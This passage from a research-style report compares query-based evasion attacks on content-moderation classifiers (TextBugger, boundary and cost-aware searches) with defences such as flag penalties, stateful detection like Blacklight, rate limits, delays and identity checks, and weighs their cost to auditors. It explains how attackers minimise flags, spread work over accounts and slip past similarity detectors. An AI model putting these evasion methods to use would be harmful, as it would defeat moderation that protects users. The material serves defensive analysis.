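That service didn't penalise flags, so the team estimated what would happen on a platform with rules like Meta's. Meta's 2023 policy blocked an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. If the attacker abandons each account after seven violations, the original attack uses 25 accounts and the new one uses 12. An attacker could use fewer by waiting out the one-day block.

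### When unflagged posts also use up accounts

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. They based this estimate on Meta's rules and X's limit at the time, 2,400 posts a day. At those ratios, an attacker can benefit from sending hundreds of extra unflagged posts to avoid one flag.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, objected that this gives almost no weight to unflagged queries. In their example, an attack on X makes 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten flags, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. But if the attacker also opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit, the unflagged queries use up about 400 accounts.

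Their own search uses the ratio of the two costs to choose where to test. If a flagged query costs *c* times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker first tests the point 1/(*c* + 1) of the way from the version that passes to the original, then does the same on whatever range remains. When the costs are equal, the first test is at the midpoint. When *c* is 4, it is a fifth of the way along, so most tests are not flagged. As *c* grows, the search approaches the method of taking one small step at a time.

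Salmani and colleagues also changed how the attacks estimate gradients, so that more of the test pictures fall on the unflagged side. Together, the changes improved results by up to 40% in some settings. The benefit was large when a flagged query cost 100 or 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, but small when it cost two or five times as much.

X's current limit of 50 posts a day for unverified accounts lowers the ratio from 240 to 5. Under the old limit, an unflagged post used 1/2,400 of an account's daily allowance, while a flagged one used a tenth of the account's life. An unflagged post now uses 1/50 of the daily allowance, so the million unflagged posts in the example would take 20,000 accounts instead of 400. A strict posting limit therefore removes most of the advantage of avoiding flags by posting more. An attacker could wait for the next day instead of opening new accounts, but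 the attack would take longer.

### What carries over to text

These experiments all used images, but the cost formula applies unchanged to text. Text attacks often look worse under it than their query counts suggest.

In the recipe example with a threshold of 0.5, the site blocked five of the attacker's first six texts. A site that closes accounts after five flags would have closed the attacker's account before they could post the version with "daft". A more careful attacker would have stopped testing at the third text, the first one the site published, and posted the finished comment after two flags.

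Programs such as TextBugger start from the harmful text and alter it until it passes, so the site flags nearly all their queries. TextBugger makes 51 queries for a 30-word comment, and the site would flag at least 46 of them. Even if the posting form returned the scores that the program needs, the attack would require ten accounts if each were limited to five flags.

Copying a classifier through a posting form would also take many accounts, because a useful copy has to learn from harmful examples as well as harmless ones. If half of the 1,207 texts used for the best actively trained copy of Datumbox had been flagged, the copying would have taken about 120 accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues leave open how many flags such copying needs.

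The egg-dropping method has not been tested on text. An attacker can move a picture towards the original in 10,000 tiny steps, but a comment with four replaced words has only four words to restore. Restoring them one at a time would take few queries, at most four, but halving the range takes only two or three, so there are few flags to save. The words also don't form a single line, since one restored insult may trigger a flag while the other three are harmless. Salmani and colleagues mention the same obstacle for attacks on language models, where their method is hard to adapt because text is discrete.

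On a posting form, each query that isn't flagged gets published, so an attacker who starts with a garbled version of a message and gradually restores the original wording publishes a series of odd comments that readers can report.

### Looking for many versions of the same text

Penalties for flags don't limit the unflagged queries in an attacker's search. Stateful detection applies to both flagged and unflagged queries, because it keeps a record of earlier queries and checks whether a new one is a small variation on them, whatever label the classifier gives it.

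*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an early version for images. The system stores each account's recent queries as vectors, using a neural network that gives similar vectors to pictures that look alike. For each new query, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar stored queries. If the average is below a threshold, the system reports an attack, closes the account and clears its stored queries. The team set the threshold so that ordinary pictures would trigger it 0.1% of the time.

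They ran two label-only attacks on a classifier of small pictures. Both eventually succeeded every time, but the system detected them repeatedly:

| Attack | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary | 14,720 | 288 |

The attacker loses an account with each detection, so the team concluded that an attacker would need at least 200 accounts to produce a single altered picture. Even when the team disguised the queries, for example by changing the brightness or rotating the picture, every version of the NES attack triggered at least 100 detections on average.

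Both attacks averaged 51 queries per detection. The system needs 50 earlier queries to compare with, so it was detecting the attacks almost as early as it could. The 50-query requirement is a limitation for text, where many attacks need fewer than 51 queries. With these settings, the system would never detect an attacker who tried ten rewrites of a post.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) removed both the 50-query minimum and the reliance on accounts. It splits each picture into short overlapping segments and turns each segment into a number using a secret value, so that attackers can't predict the result. It keeps 50 of these numbers as a fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query from any account, Blacklight rejects the new query, so spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't hide it.

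Blacklight detected all eight attacks tested on four image classifiers, usually after two to eight queries. When it rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly matched 0.37% of pictures of similar objects and 1.74% of video frames.

Li, Shan and colleagues also tried a simple version for text, which makes fingerprints from the vectors that represent words. They tested it on film reviews with three attacks:

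| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 86% | 537 | 0% |
| TextFooler | 100% | 669 | 0% |
| A label-only attack | 100% | 4,642 | 0% |

Blacklight caught each attack after two queries on average and detected at least 99.7% of attack queries. The attack programs change a few words at a time in a long review, so most of the text stays the same and its fingerprints match those of earlier queries. A language model that rewrites the whole post would leave far fewer matching segments. Attacks on short comments may also be harder to detect, because one replaced word is a larger part of the text.

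The false positive rate on film reviews was 0.49%. At that rate, a service handling 500 million requests a day, as Perspective did at its peak, would wrongly reject about 2.5 million texts a day. The rate could be higher on a forum, because people often post the same birthday greeting, slogan or petition but rarely write nearly identical film reviews.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) explain in an earlier version of their paper that they reject queries instead of banning accounts because a ban makes each false positive more damaging, and attackers with many accounts can carry on anyway. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that any such system has to trade detection against false positives. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that comparing queries only in pairs makes the problem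 worse, because two harmless queries can be very similar by chance.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) acknowledge in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that later attacks have weakened these defences by adapting to them. Their system adds a second check to reduce false positives. It looks for a pattern in the scores over time, which appears when an attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers but not when a security camera submits similar frames. With this check, the false positive rate in their image tests was at most 6%, compared with 42% for another recent system.

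The second check might not help much on a comment site, because someone who softens a comment after a warning is, like an attacker, submitting a slight variation in response to the classifier's output. Talk's warnings encourage people to do this. A site could exempt the first edit after a warning, but that would also give attackers one retry without penalty.

### Four kinds of limit on the same attacks

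Most sites will use simpler measures than stateful detection. We can compare these measures using three invented attacks on a posting form. The first is a long search with 100 submissions, 75 of them flagged. The second tries ten rewrites and succeeds on the last, and the third succeeds on its first submission. In the table, the attacker waits for each answer before sending a submission that depends on it.

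| Rule | 100 submissions | Ten submissions | One submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 posts a day | 2 days | same day | no delay |
| Ten posts a day | 10 days | same day | no delay |
| 50 posts a day, then five after the third flag | 20 days | 2 days | no delay |
| Account closed after five flags | 15 accounts | 2 accounts | 1 account |
| Every decision delayed by an hour | 100 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |

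A flat rate limit slows only attackers whose searches take many submissions, and it burdens everyone who posts a lot, such as people commenting on a live match or a volunteer answering questions on a forum.

A limit that tightens after flags slows the long search twice as much as the stricter flat limit does, without slowing a busy user who has no flags. It also slows the shorter search somewhat. However, an attacker with 20 accounts can finish the long search in a day by making five submissions from each.

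This kind of limit also punishes people whose harmless posts the classifier misjudges. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial services in 2024 on several sets of texts. The table shows how often each one flagged harmless texts in a set of online comments, and how many such comments a person could post on average before the fifth flag:

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Comments before the fifth flag |
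|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 152 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 67 |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 29 |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 25 |
| Google Cloud | 58.4% | 9 |

Some of these services have since changed, and a site could reduce the errors by raising its threshold, but the errors aren't spread evenly. The services often flagged replies that opposed hate speech, slurs that people had reclaimed, and harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQIA+ people. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half were harmless, but Google's service classified 385 as toxic. An automatic penalty for flags would restrict many of the people moderation is supposed to protect. A site can avoid much of this by counting only flags that a moderator has confirmed, though that takes staff and gives the attacker more time.

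Identity checks make the other rules harder to get around. Chen and colleagues suggest tying each account to a credit card, a phone number or a fee. This mainly affects attackers who go through many accounts. At $2 an account, the Boundary attack's 288 detections would cost $576, while the attacker who succeeds immediately would pay $2. The checks also exclude people without a card or a phone of their own, and discourage those with good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone writing about an abusive partner. They are less useful if attackers can buy accounts that have already passed them.

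A delay slows attacks in which each submission depends on the answer to the last one, and attackers can't avoid it by using extra accounts. The added time depends on the number of rounds. TextBugger's 51 queries fit into five rounds, one to rank the words and one for each altered word, so a one-hour delay would make the attack take five hours. With the same delay, the 100 rounds of the universal search against OpenAI's endpoint would take about four days.

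The delay has to apply to accepted posts too. If a site publishes acceptable posts at once and delays only rejection notices, the attacker can infer a rejection when a post doesn't appear. Delaying every post makes all honest users wait, which may be tolerable under a newspaper article but would ruin a live chat. Chen and colleagues propose a milder version, in which the site delays only the ban, by a random number of queries. The attacker still sees each label immediately but can't tell which query triggered the ban.

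### The burden on auditors

Outside researchers who audit moderation systems for errors need far more queries than most attackers do. The study by Hartmann and colleagues used more than five million queries across the five services, which at the time allowed between one and 25 queries a second. At one per second, sending them all would take 58 days. One analysis required two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and to Microsoft's service. A volume limit low enough to hinder a 1,000-query attack would make an audit of this size impossible.

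Auditors' queries also resemble an attack. To test for bias, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the name of the group in a sentence and compared the scores. They also measured how much each word contributed to a score. Both methods produce long runs of nearly identical texts, which stateful detection is designed to catch. About half of the texts in their datasets were hateful, so if the classifier was accurate, a rule that closed an account after five flags would stop an auditor after about ten queries. Five million queries would then take about half a million accounts.

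Delays and identity checks are much easier on auditors. They can prepare most of their texts in advance, so holding every answer for an hour would delay a large audit by little more than an hour. A university team can also usually prove who it is.

A provider could therefore keep strict limits for ordinary accounts and give registered auditors a larger quota and no penalties for flagged submissions. But the provider would then decide who may audit it, perhaps by criteria as opaque as Jigsaw's were for Perspective, and could withdraw access from a critic. An independent body could choose the auditors instead, but the provider would still know which accounts belonged to auditors and could treat their queries differently.
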